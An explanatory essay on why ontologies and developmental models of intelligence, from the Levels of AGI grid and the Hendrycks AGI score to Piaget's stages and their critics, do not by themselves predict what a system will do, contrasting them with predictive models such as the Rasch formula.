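# Formal theories of intelligence, and why describing how minds develop does not predict what a system will do

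## Three kinds of theory: what intelligence is, how it develops, what a system will do

Intelligence is whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly by testing people, and computer scientists have tried to build it since the 1950s. Both groups have produced theories of intelligence. Such a theory is formal if its author defines the terms precisely enough, with a formula, a closed list of parts or a scoring rule, that two people applying it to the same system should get the same result.

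An *ontology of intelligence* is an account of what intelligence is and what kinds or parts it has. People use it to classify systems. A *developmental model* is an account of how abilities arise and change as a mind grows or as engineers train a system. A *predictive model* is a rule for using measurements available beforehand to make a checkable claim about what a system will do. Someone who knows what intelligence is and how it develops usually still can't predict what an intelligent system will do.

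Suppose a seven-year-old child, a chess program and a language model each try a puzzle that psychologists call the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for the first time. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots, and it has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In the test, a dealer hands the player cards that differ in colour, shape and number, and the player has to sort them by a secret rule. After each card, the dealer says only "right" or "wrong". Once the player has worked out the rule, the dealer changes it without warning.

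An ontology, or theory of what intelligence is, lets us classify the players. The child has a broad intelligence, the chess program has a deep but very narrow one, and people disagree about the language model. A developmental model describes how each player acquired its abilities. Followers of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who held that children's thought passes through stages in a fixed order, would ask which stage the child has reached. An engineer would look at the language model's training curve, which records how its error fell as it trained on more text. The chess program may have no development to describe, if programmers wrote its rules by hand. None of these descriptions is yet a prediction like "the child will place at least 20 of the next 30 cards correctly", which half an hour of play could show to be false.

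A single work can offer a good deal about what intelligence is and where it came from without predicting what a system will do. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described human intelligence as a "supersystem" of many interdependent parts and traced it to natural selection. He then asked how far truths about humans can predict truths about AIs, and warned that an AI's development need not repeat the order in which human abilities evolved. Even if all of this is correct, a reader can't use it to work out how many cards a particular AI will sort in the card game.

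### A grid for classifying AI systems

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most tasks at least as well as a person. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of it and proposes six principles that a useful definition should meet. The definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so it shouldn't require consciousness or human-like thinking. It should include both performance (how well) and generality (how widely). It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not require a body. Demonstrating that the system can do the work should be enough, even if no one has deployed it. The test tasks should resemble ones that people value in real life. Finally, the definition should set out levels of progress towards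 AGI, as the levels of automated driving do, instead of a single threshold.

"Levels of AGI" classifies systems on a grid, with performance down the side and generality across the top. Performance percentiles are relative to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
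|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | none | calculator software | people doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4 Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
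| 5 Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on *most* tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at Level 1 (Emerging) because it wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but handled mathematics and factual questions at the Emerging level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that systems from about 2024 were still Emerging on this scheme.

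The grid classes Stockfish, a chess program, as superhuman but narrow, and "narrow" correctly implies that it will fail at card sorting. But anyone who knew that the program takes in a chess position and puts out a move could already have predicted that. The language model's result is in doubt, and the grid does little to help predict it. A Level 1 general system may perform at Level 2 or even 3 on some tasks, so either success or failure at card sorting would fit the rating.

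Part of the trouble is that Morris and colleagues deliberately left the tasks open. They proposed no benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), did not say which tasks make up generality, and did not set the share a system must pass, though they guessed it would be very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, classes the grid as a "capability ontology" and finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified, with no settled procedure for revising either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), objected that the grid treats generality as either present or absent. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse those tasks are. Those degrees would sort systems more finely but would not predict which unfamiliar task a system will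 master next.

*Levels of AGI* makes some forecasts. For example, Morris and colleagues expect an AI that drives the work while a human guides it to be "possible" with Virtuoso narrow systems and "likely" with Expert AGI. But the forecasts have no dates or probabilities, so they are hard to prove wrong. The paper also warns that a system may perform below its rating in ordinary use. Dall-E 2, an image generator, is rated Expert for the pictures it can produce, but may work at the Competent level in practice because most users struggle to write the prompts that get the best out of it.

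### An ability list with a score

An ontology can be much more specific than this. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and then lists what such an adult can do. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), psychologists' standard classification of human abilities. CHC has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. One version of CHC has sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch,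 and built their ten areas from the rest. Each area counts for 10% of the total score.

| Area | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic through calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | novel problems that habit cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
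| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without invented facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
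| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have published a score for any later model. In August 2026, their website for the definition still listed 27% and 57%.

GPT-5's 57% is a share of points, not its chance of winning the card game, and the points depend on weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose and call one of many possible configurations. Their list includes this same puzzle. Under on-the-spot reasoning, an item named "adaptation" covers the ability to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback, with the Wisconsin test as the example. Adaptation is worth 1%, and GPT-5 got 0. A forecaster could therefore use the 57% total, the 70% for reasoning, or the zero for adaptation. The zero is clearly the one to use, because a system that failed a task yesterday will probably fail a near copy of it today, but that rule works without any theory of intelligence.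 For a puzzle that resembles nothing on the list, the definition has no rule for choosing among the numbers or combining them.

The profile does support some modest inferences. A model that scores zero on long-term memory storage will very likely fail when someone asks it, in a new session, for the address they mentioned last week, unless engineers have attached an external store of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such patches "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. They also say that the total score could mislead, because a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile and say that the measure does not directly predict automation.

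*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes the criticism of totals further. A plain sum lets strength in mathematics make up for a complete absence of memory, so the paper recomputes the score with an exponent that controls how much weak areas lower it. Under a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), a single zero makes the whole score zero, so GPT-5's score falls from 57% to zero even though the system's behaviour is the same.

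*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's successor to its own grid, contains another taxonomy of human abilities that an AGI should match. It criticises existing efforts for missing parts of human cognition and for weak comparisons with human performance. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the taxonomy in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, together with a public hackathon to build the tests, so the classification came before the measurements.

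People still disagree about when to use the term AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that definitions are there to help people identify important concepts, and that anyone who wants to call Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI can do so, even though AI today is superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others.

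### What makes a definition good

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar dispute over the meaning of "probability". He thought that a scholar who defines such a term replaces a loose everyday concept with a sharper one for use in science, and that the replacement can be satisfactory, or more satisfactory than its rivals, but not right or wrong. Carnap gave four tests of a satisfactory replacement, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies them to definitions meant to cover both humans and AI.

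*Similarity* means that the new concept fits most cases in which people used the old one. This criterion alone rules out defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. The fit need not be perfect. Zoologists' "fish" excludes whales, which the older word included, and the change was good for science. *Exactness* means that the rules for using the concept don't shift from case to case. Chen's example of a bad word is "memory", because an engineer can add memory to a machine but nobody can add it to a person. *Fruitfulness* means that the concept helps people state general laws, as temperature does throughout physics. *Simplicity* comes last and matters mainly for choosing between concepts that do equally well on the other three.

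Of the four criteria, only fruitfulness bears on prediction. A definition can match ordinary usage and be exact and simple while implying nothing about what any system will do next. The speed at which a system solves 1,000 equations is an exact and simple quantity, but people have to find out whether it correlates with anything else. Carnap knew of cases in which psychologists had defined a quantity by describing a test precisely, hoped to find laws connecting it with other quantities, found none, and dropped it.

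Chen breaks fruitfulness into two practical checks, testability and reflection. Testability means that researchers can run the test with the resources they have. Reflection means that if one subject beats another in the test, then, other things being equal, that subject should also be likely to do better in similar real situations. This comes close to requiring prediction, though only of who will do better, not of how well either will do.

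His treatment of IQ tests shows how much can depend on reflection. The psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is what the tests test. This idea is useful for people because scores on different mental tests correlate positively, so a person's results on some tests help predict their results on others. But Chen cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.43 between measures of intelligence and complex problem solving, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. The correlations found among humans may not hold among AI systems at all. Engineers have built programs that solve IQ-test problems and little else, and a model's training text may have contained the test questions.

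Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. This seems the most serious worry about using any list of human abilities to forecast what a system will do, including the ten areas of Hendrycks and colleagues. CHC grouped abilities by which ones go together in people. A child who reasons well with shapes, for example, will probably also do well on a card-sorting task that tests adaptation. But GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for adaptation.

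After reviewing six definitions, Chen argues that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. The system makes these predictions, which is easy to confuse with someone predicting the system. A theory that defines intelligent systems as good predictors may still be useless to a person who wants to predict what such a system will do.

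### Explaining is different from predicting

Statisticians face a similar problem. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates explanatory modelling, which uses data to test a causal theory, from predictive modelling, which uses data to forecast new observations. A third kind, descriptive modelling, summarises data compactly. She found that researchers in many fields assume that a model that explains well must also predict well. Among 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, 52 empirical papers made predictive claims, but only seven of those used proper predictive modelling or testing.

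A predictive model needs inputs that someone can measure *before* the event; a rule that turns those inputs into an answer without fresh judgement each time; a stated output, such as a number, a range or a ranking; and an *out-of-sample test*, a check on cases that nobody used to build the model. Shmueli illustrates the first requirement with wine. The barrel helps to explain why a vintage turned out well, but a forecaster can't use it while the grapes are still on the vine. Similarly, a player's errors on the first ten cards of the card game may account well for the final score, but nobody can use them to predict it before play starts. Forecasters hold some data back for the out-of-sample test because a model can closely fit the cases used to build it and still fail on the next one.

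It would be natural to think that the true theory, if someone had it, would pass such a test better than any false one. Shmueli shows that this is wrong, starting from a standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the part of prediction error that no model can remove. Bias comes from having the wrong model, and estimation variance comes from estimating the model's parameters from a limited sample. A scientist who wants the truth tries to drive bias to zero, while a forecaster cares only about the total error and may accept some bias if doing so reduces variance by more.

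Some invented numbers make the trade visible. Suppose a child's score at card sorting really does depend on two things, age and last night's sleep, and that each extra hour of sleep adds half a point. Luck moves scores by about 3 points either way (a standard deviation of 3), and sleep varies by about an hour among children of the same age. A researcher with data on n children can fit the true model, with both causes, or a false one that ignores sleep. In this case Shmueli's condition says that the false model predicts better, on average, whenever

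3² > 0.5² × n

With 20 children the right-hand side is 5, which is less than 9, so the false model predicts better. With 100 children it is 25 and the true model predicts better, while at 36 the two do equally well. With only 20 children, the estimate of the half-point effect is typically off by about 0.67 points, more than the effect itself, so including it makes the predictions worse. In general, the false simple model does better relative to the true one when data are noisy or scarce, when the omitted causes are weak, and when they are strongly correlated with causes already in the model.

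This shows that forecasting success is poor evidence of truth and that truth does not guarantee forecasting success. It does not show that truth is a handicap, since the true model forecast better when there was enough data. Shmueli treats truth and forecasting success as separate dimensions and holds that every model has some score on each. Sailors long navigated by Ptolemaic astronomy, which rests on a false picture of the heavens. Darwin's theory of evolution explains a great deal, but Shmueli lists it among the theories whose predictive accuracy scientists cannot test.

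### A small model that does predict

The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, is about as plain as a predictive model of ability can be. Test designers use it to relate people to test questions. Each person gets one number for ability, each question gets one number for difficulty, both on the same scale, and

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the numbers matters. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is 50%. A player with ability 2 who faces a puzzle of difficulty 1 has a gap of 1, which gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Against a puzzle of difficulty 3 the gap is −1, and the chance is 1/(1 + 2.72), or 27%.

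The player's ability is a *latent ability*, which nobody observes directly and which the tester estimates from the player's earlier results. The tester estimates the puzzle's difficulty from how other players did on it. Both numbers are therefore available before the attempt, provided the tester doesn't use the result being forecast to estimate them. One failure on the hard puzzle proves little, but if the player tries a hundred new puzzles of difficulty 3 and solves 70, the forecast of 27% was wrong.

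As an ontology, the Rasch model is close to empty, because it doesn't describe what the ability consists of or where it came from. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows individuals to perform well in a *range* of information-processing tasks, and adds that in moving from tasks to abilities we no longer have a clear definition of the tasks. This causes problems when the Rasch model is applied to the three players. If a tester estimates the chess program's ability from chess problems, the result doesn't predict how well it will sort cards. The language model has the same problem, though less obviously. A single ability number implies that anyone with a good chance at a hard question has a better chance at every easier one. A system that can do calculus but can't work out a sorting rule breaks that pattern, if card sorting is the easier task for people.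 Later researchers have responded by giving each kind of demand its own scale.

### Four questions for any theory

The same four questions apply to any theory of intelligence, including Piaget's stages, the Rasch formula, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure. That measure scores a system by its expected reward across all computable environments.

A theory can forecast something only if its inputs can be obtained in advance. The *Levels of AGI* grid requires test results on tasks that nobody has yet finalized. The Hendrycks definition requires graders' judgements on described tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different scores.

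Theories differ in what they output, which may be a cell in a grid, a total or a probability of success. Only the probability refers to a future event. Outputs also differ in whether they describe what a system *can* do or what it *will* do. For example, a child who can sort every card may prefer to build a house with them.

We should be able to say in advance what result would count against a theory. The language model's Level 1 rating stands whether or not the model sorts the cards, but the result could count against the Rasch forecast.

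Judging a theory's predictions requires a record of how they turned out, ideally on cases that came after the theory. The Hendrycks paper contains one dated forecast, made in October 2025, that an AGI score of 100% was "unlikely in the next year". The forecast came from the researchers' judgement of the remaining obstacles, not from the scoring method. The year is now almost up and Huang has declared AGI achieved, but GPT-6 Astra has no official score to check either claim against.

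## Stage theories of the mind, and their formal version

Jean Piaget built the best-known model of how the human mind develops by watching and questioning children for some fifty years. He held that thought passes through four stages. In the *sensorimotor* stage, from birth to about two, babies know things by handling them, and they gradually learn that a toy hidden under a blanket still exists. In the *preoperational* stage, from about two to seven, children use words and mental images but tend to judge by how things look. In the *concrete-operational* stage, from about seven to eleven, they reason logically about objects in front of them. In the *formal-operational* stage, which begins at eleven or twelve, they can reason about hypothetical cases and work through combinations systematically.

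Piaget held that the order of the stages never changes, though children in one society might reach a stage years later than children in another. He also held that each stage has a single underlying organisation, which accounts for the child's main patterns of thought. If so, a tester should be able to identify a child's stage with one task and then predict how the child will do on many others.

### One kind of task, passed at four ages

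Piaget's most famous tasks concern *conservation*, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. To test conservation of number, an experimenter lays out two rows of six counters, paired one to one, and asks whether one row has more. The child says they have the same number. The experimenter spreads out one row while the child watches, then asks again. A typical four-year-old says the longer row now has more, while a typical seven-year-old says the rows still have the same number and can explain that the counters were only moved, or that they could be pushed back.

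In other versions of the task, the experimenter rolls one of two equal balls of clay into a sausage. The ages are the approximate ones usually given for Piaget's tasks.

| Quantity | Question after the change | Usual age of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Does one row have more counters? | 6–7 |
| Mass | Is there still the same amount of clay? | 7–8 |
| Weight | Would the two pieces still balance on a scale? | 9–10 |
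| Volume | Would the two pieces raise the water in a glass equally? | 11–12 |

The same argument, that nobody added or removed anything, answers all four questions. Yet for about two years, a typical child says that the sausage contains as much clay as the ball but denies that it weighs as much. Piaget called this kind of lag between tasks that share the same logic *horizontal décalage*, from the French for a gap or shift.

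Décalage is a problem for a theory of unified stages because the lags are so long. Children conserve number roughly five years before they conserve volume, a longer gap than the whole concrete-operational stage is supposed to last. So someone who knows only that a child is in that stage can't say which of the four tasks the child will pass. Lags also appear within a single row of the table. The neuropsychologist Marcel Kinsbourne reported that children could conserve sets of three objects before sets of five, and five before seven, and that they conserved sweets earlier than plain tokens.

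One defence is that the tasks were badly matched. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a psychologist at Piaget's university, pointed to newer Genevan studies in which children showed one form of volume conservation at about eight, the same age as weight conservation. In those studies, a harder form of weight conservation appeared as late as the harder form of volume conservation. If that is right, the lags may partly disappear. But a forecaster would need to know which form of the concept an unfamiliar task requires before any child has tried it, and the theory gives no way to find out.

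### When does a stage explain anything?

Brainerd (1978) argued in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* that many stage explanations are circular. In Brainerd's example, a mother asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb, and a follower of Freud replies that he is in the oral stage. The only sign that the boy is in the oral stage is that he sucks things, so the reply restates the behavior without explaining it.

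Brainerd set three conditions for a stage to explain behaviour. The theorist has to describe behaviour that changes with age, propose causes for the change, and supply a way to measure those causes separately from the behaviour. A stage model of salamander embryos meets all three. An embryo in the "flexure" stage contracts when someone touches its skin, and an anatomist can check the state of its nervous system without touching the skin. Piaget described plenty of behaviour and discussed some general causes, but he gave no way to measure those causes apart from children's answers to his tasks.

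Piaget had also listed five criteria that he thought would establish that the stages are real. Brainerd considered three of them together because each amounts to claiming that some behaviours always appear before others. He replied that the order is often built into the tests. Multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition, so a valid test of multiplication also tests addition, and no child should pass the first and fail the second. He called this kind of order a *measurement sequence*. Children everywhere learn to multiply before they learn calculus, but nobody concludes from this that the brain has a multiplication stage and a calculus stage.

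Another criterion was that each stage has its own mental structure, which Piaget described with algebra. One of his problems involves a snail crawling on a board that can itself slide along a table. One can leave this system alone, reverse the snail, reverse the board, or reverse both. Reversing the snail and then the board is the same as reversing both, and doing any of the four operations twice restores the starting state. Mathematicians call this pattern the Klein four-group. Children don't usually solve the snail problem until adolescence, so Piaget assigned the four-group to the formal-operational stage. Brainerd pointed out that a problem with two rows of counters, each of which can be lengthened or shortened, has the same four operations, and children solve it years earlier. In his view, the algebra describes the puzzle and needn't describe anything in the child's mind.

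The remaining criterion, equilibration, could have supported Piaget's case. If a stage is a period of balance between upheavals, then new abilities should come in bursts with quiet periods between them. Brainerd accepted that such bursts would suggest a common cause. But according to the research he reviewed, concrete-operational skills appear gradually. Some, such as putting sticks in order of length, appear before the stage is supposed to begin, and others, such as comparing a class with one of its own subclasses, appear after it is supposed to have ended.

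### The replies

The journal published commentaries alongside the article and printed further replies four years later in *Continuing commentary* (1982). Several commentators thought Brainerd was asking too much. Robert Ennis, a specialist in the teaching of logic, noted that chemists and biologists explained things with atoms and genes before anyone could measure them separately. He argued that even "the boss snapped at you because she's in a grumpy mood" explains a little, because it rules out a blunder by the employee. Brainerd answered that scientists had always expected to find atoms and genes, and had specified properties to look for, such as an electron's charge. He described stages as "behaviors with the fine detail erased" and said it was not clear what anyone would look for to find one.

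John Flavell, who had made Piaget's work widely known in the United States, thought Brainerd had confused the causes of a stage with the behaviour it explains. A stage could account for a child's answers even if nobody knew what had caused it. Flavell nonetheless agreed that Piaget's model was in serious trouble. Thomas Berndt, a psychologist at Yale, attacked the idea of measurement sequences. A child who memorises the times tables might be able to multiply before she can add, so whether one skill contains another depends on how children do the task, not on logic alone. He also thought Brainerd had misunderstood the counters task. To conserve number, a child needs only to imagine pushing the row back together, whereas the snail problem requires using two operations at once.

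The replies most relevant to forecasting came from people who thought description could be enough. Tracy Kendler, who studied learning in children, argued that placing a child in the second of three stages is a claim about what the child will do next, which events could prove false. Kinsbourne similarly argued that anyone who knows the principle behind a stage can predict which other tasks the child will pass. Both seem right. A doctor can use a growth chart without knowing what makes bones grow. So even if Brainerd was correct that Piaget's stages explain nothing, they might still have predicted a lot.

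Kurt Fischer, who was developing a stage theory of his own, wrote that Piaget's predictions about which skills develop in sequence were often wrong, and that his predictions about which develop together were usually wrong. Any two things that grow with age will correlate in a group of mixed ages, so the correlations between tasks that supporters often cited did not show that skills develop together. In one study of two- to seven-year-olds, Fischer and his colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between skill at classifying objects and shoe size.

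Some results supported Piaget. Herman Epstein, a biologist, cited a 1974 study of children aged six to eleven with IQs of 160. They performed like children of about ten to eighteen on intelligence tests, yet none showed formal operations until close to age eleven. The result could easily have gone against Piaget, and it is evidence for a real age limit. But Ennis and others had found that primary school children solve many of the logic problems Piaget thought only adolescents could solve, so the limit seems to depend on the tasks chosen.

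Training experiments offer a better test, because the tester assigns each child's stage before knowing the outcome. Researchers in Geneva had claimed that some children learn more than others from lessons on conservation because they are already at or near the concrete-operational stage. Brainerd reviewed the training studies and found that children's stage before the lessons had not predicted how much they learned. Some children learned to conserve at far younger ages than Piaget's theory allows.

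A Genevan could reply that those children had learned to give the right answer without understanding it. Karmiloff-Smith described seven-year-olds who learned to balance a beam by multiplying weight by distance, and who then performed just like twelve-year-olds. Both groups could still balance the beam after the experimenter moved the pivot off centre. But when the experimenter asked them to add two more weights, the seven-year-olds put an equal weight on each end, which tips an off-centre beam. This is good evidence that the same answer can come from different thinking. It would be better evidence for stages if someone had used the theory to predict which follow-up question would expose the difference.

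### Overlapping waves

The American psychologist Robert Siegler proposed an alternative to stages in the 1980s and 1990s. In a stage theory, a child thinks one way for years and then switches to another. Siegler found that at any given time, children usually have several ways of solving a problem. As they get older, they use some methods less and others more, and new ones appear, so a graph of how often children use each method looks like a series of overlapping waves.

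Siegler's evidence came from single attempts instead of averages. When young children add 2 and 5, they may count up from one, count on from the larger number ("five, six, seven"), break the sum into easier parts, remember the answer or guess. Earlier researchers had averaged solution times over many children and problems, and found that the times rose with the size of the smaller number, as one would expect if children always counted on from the larger number. In 1987 Siegler asked children after each problem how they had solved it. They reported a mix of strategies that the averages had hidden, with counting on used in little more than a third of cases. The old model predicted solution times very well on those problems and poorly on the rest.

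Siegler also followed individual children closely over weeks of practice. A child who discovered a better method often went back to an older one on the next problem. A forecasting model should therefore estimate how often a child will use each method, instead of naming a single one. It might predict, for example, that a child will count on from the larger number in 40% of problems like these and retrieve the answer in 30%, which the next fifty problems can test. Siegler's account claims less than Piaget's, because the percentages come from watching the same child do the same kind of problem and are little help in predicting what the child will do in card sorting or clay tasks.

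### Four reasons for poor forecasts

Piaget's difficulties come from a few features that other stage models share.

A stage model usually predicts the order of stages but not their timing. Suppose a six-year-old passes a test of number conservation but fails one of mass conservation. Piaget's theory implies that the child will master mass next and then weight, but not whether mass will take two months or two years. A forecaster can fill the gap with average ages, but a table of how many children pass each task at each age would support the same forecasts without a theory of stages. And where the sequence is a measurement sequence, a forecaster could already work out the order from the definitions of the tasks.

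The tester also infers the stage from the behaviour to be predicted, so Brainerd's charge of circularity applies to prediction too. If a child is called concrete-operational because of her answers about clay, the label adds nothing to a prediction about clay. It could help predict how she will do on tasks she hasn't tried, but only if abilities within a stage develop together, and they often develop years apart (décalage).

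When a child does something that the model forbids, its defenders can reclassify the exception. A child who succeeds too early has learned a trick, and a child who fails too late has misunderstood the question. In his response to the commentaries, Brainerd showed how hard it is to rule out such excuses. Some children who have a concept will fail a test of it, and some who lack it will pass by luck, so

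share passing = share with concept × (1 − miss rate) + share without × lucky-pass rate

Suppose 60% of a class understands both number and weight conservation, and the rest understand neither. On the number test, 5% of the children who understand fail and 10% of the others pass, so 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 61% of the class passes. The weight test is stricter. On it, 30% of those who understand fail and only 5% of the others pass by luck, so 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 44% passes. Children seem to learn weight conservation later, although in this class they don't. Brainerd concluded that data of this kind can neither confirm nor refute an order of concepts, since nobody knew how often the tests wrongly failed or passed children. This undermined both his own report that certain concepts within a stage appear in sequence and another psychologist's reply that the sequence was an artefact of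 lenient tests.

Finally, what holds for a group may not hold for anyone in it. Suppose four children each go overnight from failing every conservation problem to passing every one, the first at age five, the second at six, the third at seven and the fourth at eight. The group's average rises in steps from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and with a few hundred children who changed at different ages it would look like a smooth curve. At six and a half the average is 50%, but a forecast that a child will get five out of ten problems right is wrong for all four children. Brainerd warned that gradual change in the averages could hide sudden change in each child. He proposed a model in which a child's chance of answering correctly jumps from zero to a fixed middle value, and then to one. This is much closer to a predictive model than anything in Piaget, since it yields numbers such as the total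 errors a child will make before mastering a task. But in the procedure he described, researchers would fit the model's eight parameters to the same training records that they then used to judge it, so a good fit would not show how well it predicts new data.

The Dutch psychologist Peter Molenaar made the general argument in 2004, using the term *ergodic* from physics. A process is ergodic if differences between people at one time have the same pattern as changes in one person over time. For this to hold, the same model must apply to everybody, and each person's averages and variability must stay constant. A developing child's averages change by definition, so results about differences between children don't automatically apply to any one child.

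Some invented results from a card-sorting game show how badly the two patterns can disagree.

| Child | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 seconds per card, 5 errors | 3 seconds, 4 errors | 4 seconds, 3 errors | 3 seconds, 4 errors |
| Ben | 4 seconds, 7 errors | 5 seconds, 6 errors | 6 seconds, 5 errors | 5 seconds, 6 errors |
| Cal | 6 seconds, 9 errors | 7 seconds, 8 errors | 8 seconds, 7 errors | 7 seconds, 8 errors |

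Across the children's averages, each extra second per card goes with one more error because the stronger players are also faster, but within each child an extra second goes with one fewer error because slowing down helps. On Thursday Ana's teacher tells her to take five seconds over each card. The pattern across children implies six errors, while her own record implies two. Group results can still be useful for individuals. For example, it would be safe to bet that a particular three-year-old will fail the volume task. But Molenaar's argument shows that someone has to check whether a group result applies to an individual, and that takes repeated measurements of the same person.

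### Stages for adults

Piaget's stages end in adolescence, but other theorists have continued the sequence. Robert Kegan, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, described stages that run through adult life, in which people first take their values from those around them, then form a system of their own, and in rare cases learn to hold several systems at once. G Gordon Worley III, writing on the rationalist forum LessWrong, extended Kegan's scheme into a model of "ontological development", where ontology means a person's mental map of the world. (The word has a different meaning in "ontology of intelligence".)

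Worley's model has eight stages, numbered 0 to 7. At stage 1 a mind picks out separate things, at stage 2 it relates them to each other, and at stage 3, where he places most adults, it sees them as parts of one system. At stage 4 it can compare several such systems, and at stage 5 it can fit them into a system of systems. The pattern repeats up to stage 7, which he thinks may correspond to one aspect of Buddhist enlightenment.

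Worley defines a stage by an insight that a person has absorbed so thoroughly that they could never lose it. He acknowledges that people can only infer this from behaviour and may misjudge even their own stage. He also claims that nobody can skip a stage, and that if someone seems to have done so, the observer has probably placed them too high. In his account, someone at stage 3 can imitate higher stages by working hard with simpler tools, while someone at stage 5 may act like a person at stage 3 because they haven't yet applied the insight to the rest of their life.

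These allowances might all be true of people, but together they mean that behaviour above a person's stage, behaviour below it and a missing stage can all fit the model. It is hard to think of anything a person could do that would count against it. The ban on skipping stages is also a measurement sequence in Brainerd's sense, because Worley defines each stage as containing the one before.

Worley doesn't claim otherwise. He calls the model "alchemical" rather than rigorous and scientific, and says it has helped him understand people who think differently from him and choose practices that helped him develop. That is a fair defence of a private rule of thumb, since a model can be useful in this way without being accurate. But we could test whether the model helps people understand others, for example by checking whether those who have learned it predict their colleagues' reactions better than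 those who haven't. Worley's evidence is his own experience, the experience of others who have improved their lives through similar practices, and the model's agreement with other stage models, which might share its mistakes. An earlier version of the model ended at stage 5. He added two more stages after coming to believe that they existed, and accepts that he may have to add others.

In *Do “adult developmental stages” theories have any pre-theoretic motivation?*, a forum member called Said argued that such theories have nothing to explain unless the answer to each of six questions about people is "yes". He asked defenders to answer them without using the word "stage". Does behaviour fall into clusters? Can we separate the clusters by area of life, such as religion or family? Does belonging to a cluster go with some other observable trait? Can we put the clusters in order? Is one end of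 the order better than the other? Is there any area where all this holds and where age is the trait that matters most?

One member replied that the clusters came from Kegan's own research, though nobody in the exchange described that research. Another member, gjm, objected to the question about age. He imagined a population in which everybody only moves up through the stages, but those who climb highest die youngest, so that older people are on average at *lower* stages. His point is the same as Molenaar's, though he agreed that the example is absurd as demography. A developmental theory is about the course of each person's life, and comparing people of different ages can give a wrong picture of that course. Gjm suggested looking for several traits that advance in step within each person's life, and Said leaned towards accepting this as the better test.

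Said also argued that many things fit the outline of a stage theory but don't need one to explain them. Everyone starts out unable to climb rocks, most children become able to scramble up a boulder, some people take classes, and a few become superb. Nobody proposes a theory of adult development to explain this. Gjm answered that Kegan's followers also claim that a person is usually at the same stage in different parts of life and spends most of the time clearly in one stage. That is the right claim to test, and the clay results were a problem for it in Piaget's theory too.

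### The Model of Hierarchical Complexity

The psychologist Michael Commons tried to avoid the circularity by starting with the task instead of the person. His Model of Hierarchical Complexity assigns every task an *order*, which depends on how the actions it requires build on one another. *Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS)* (Commons, Miller and colleagues, 2005) describes how to score reasoning in any subject or culture by how it organises information, regardless of its content. A person's stage is the order of the tasks they perform successfully.

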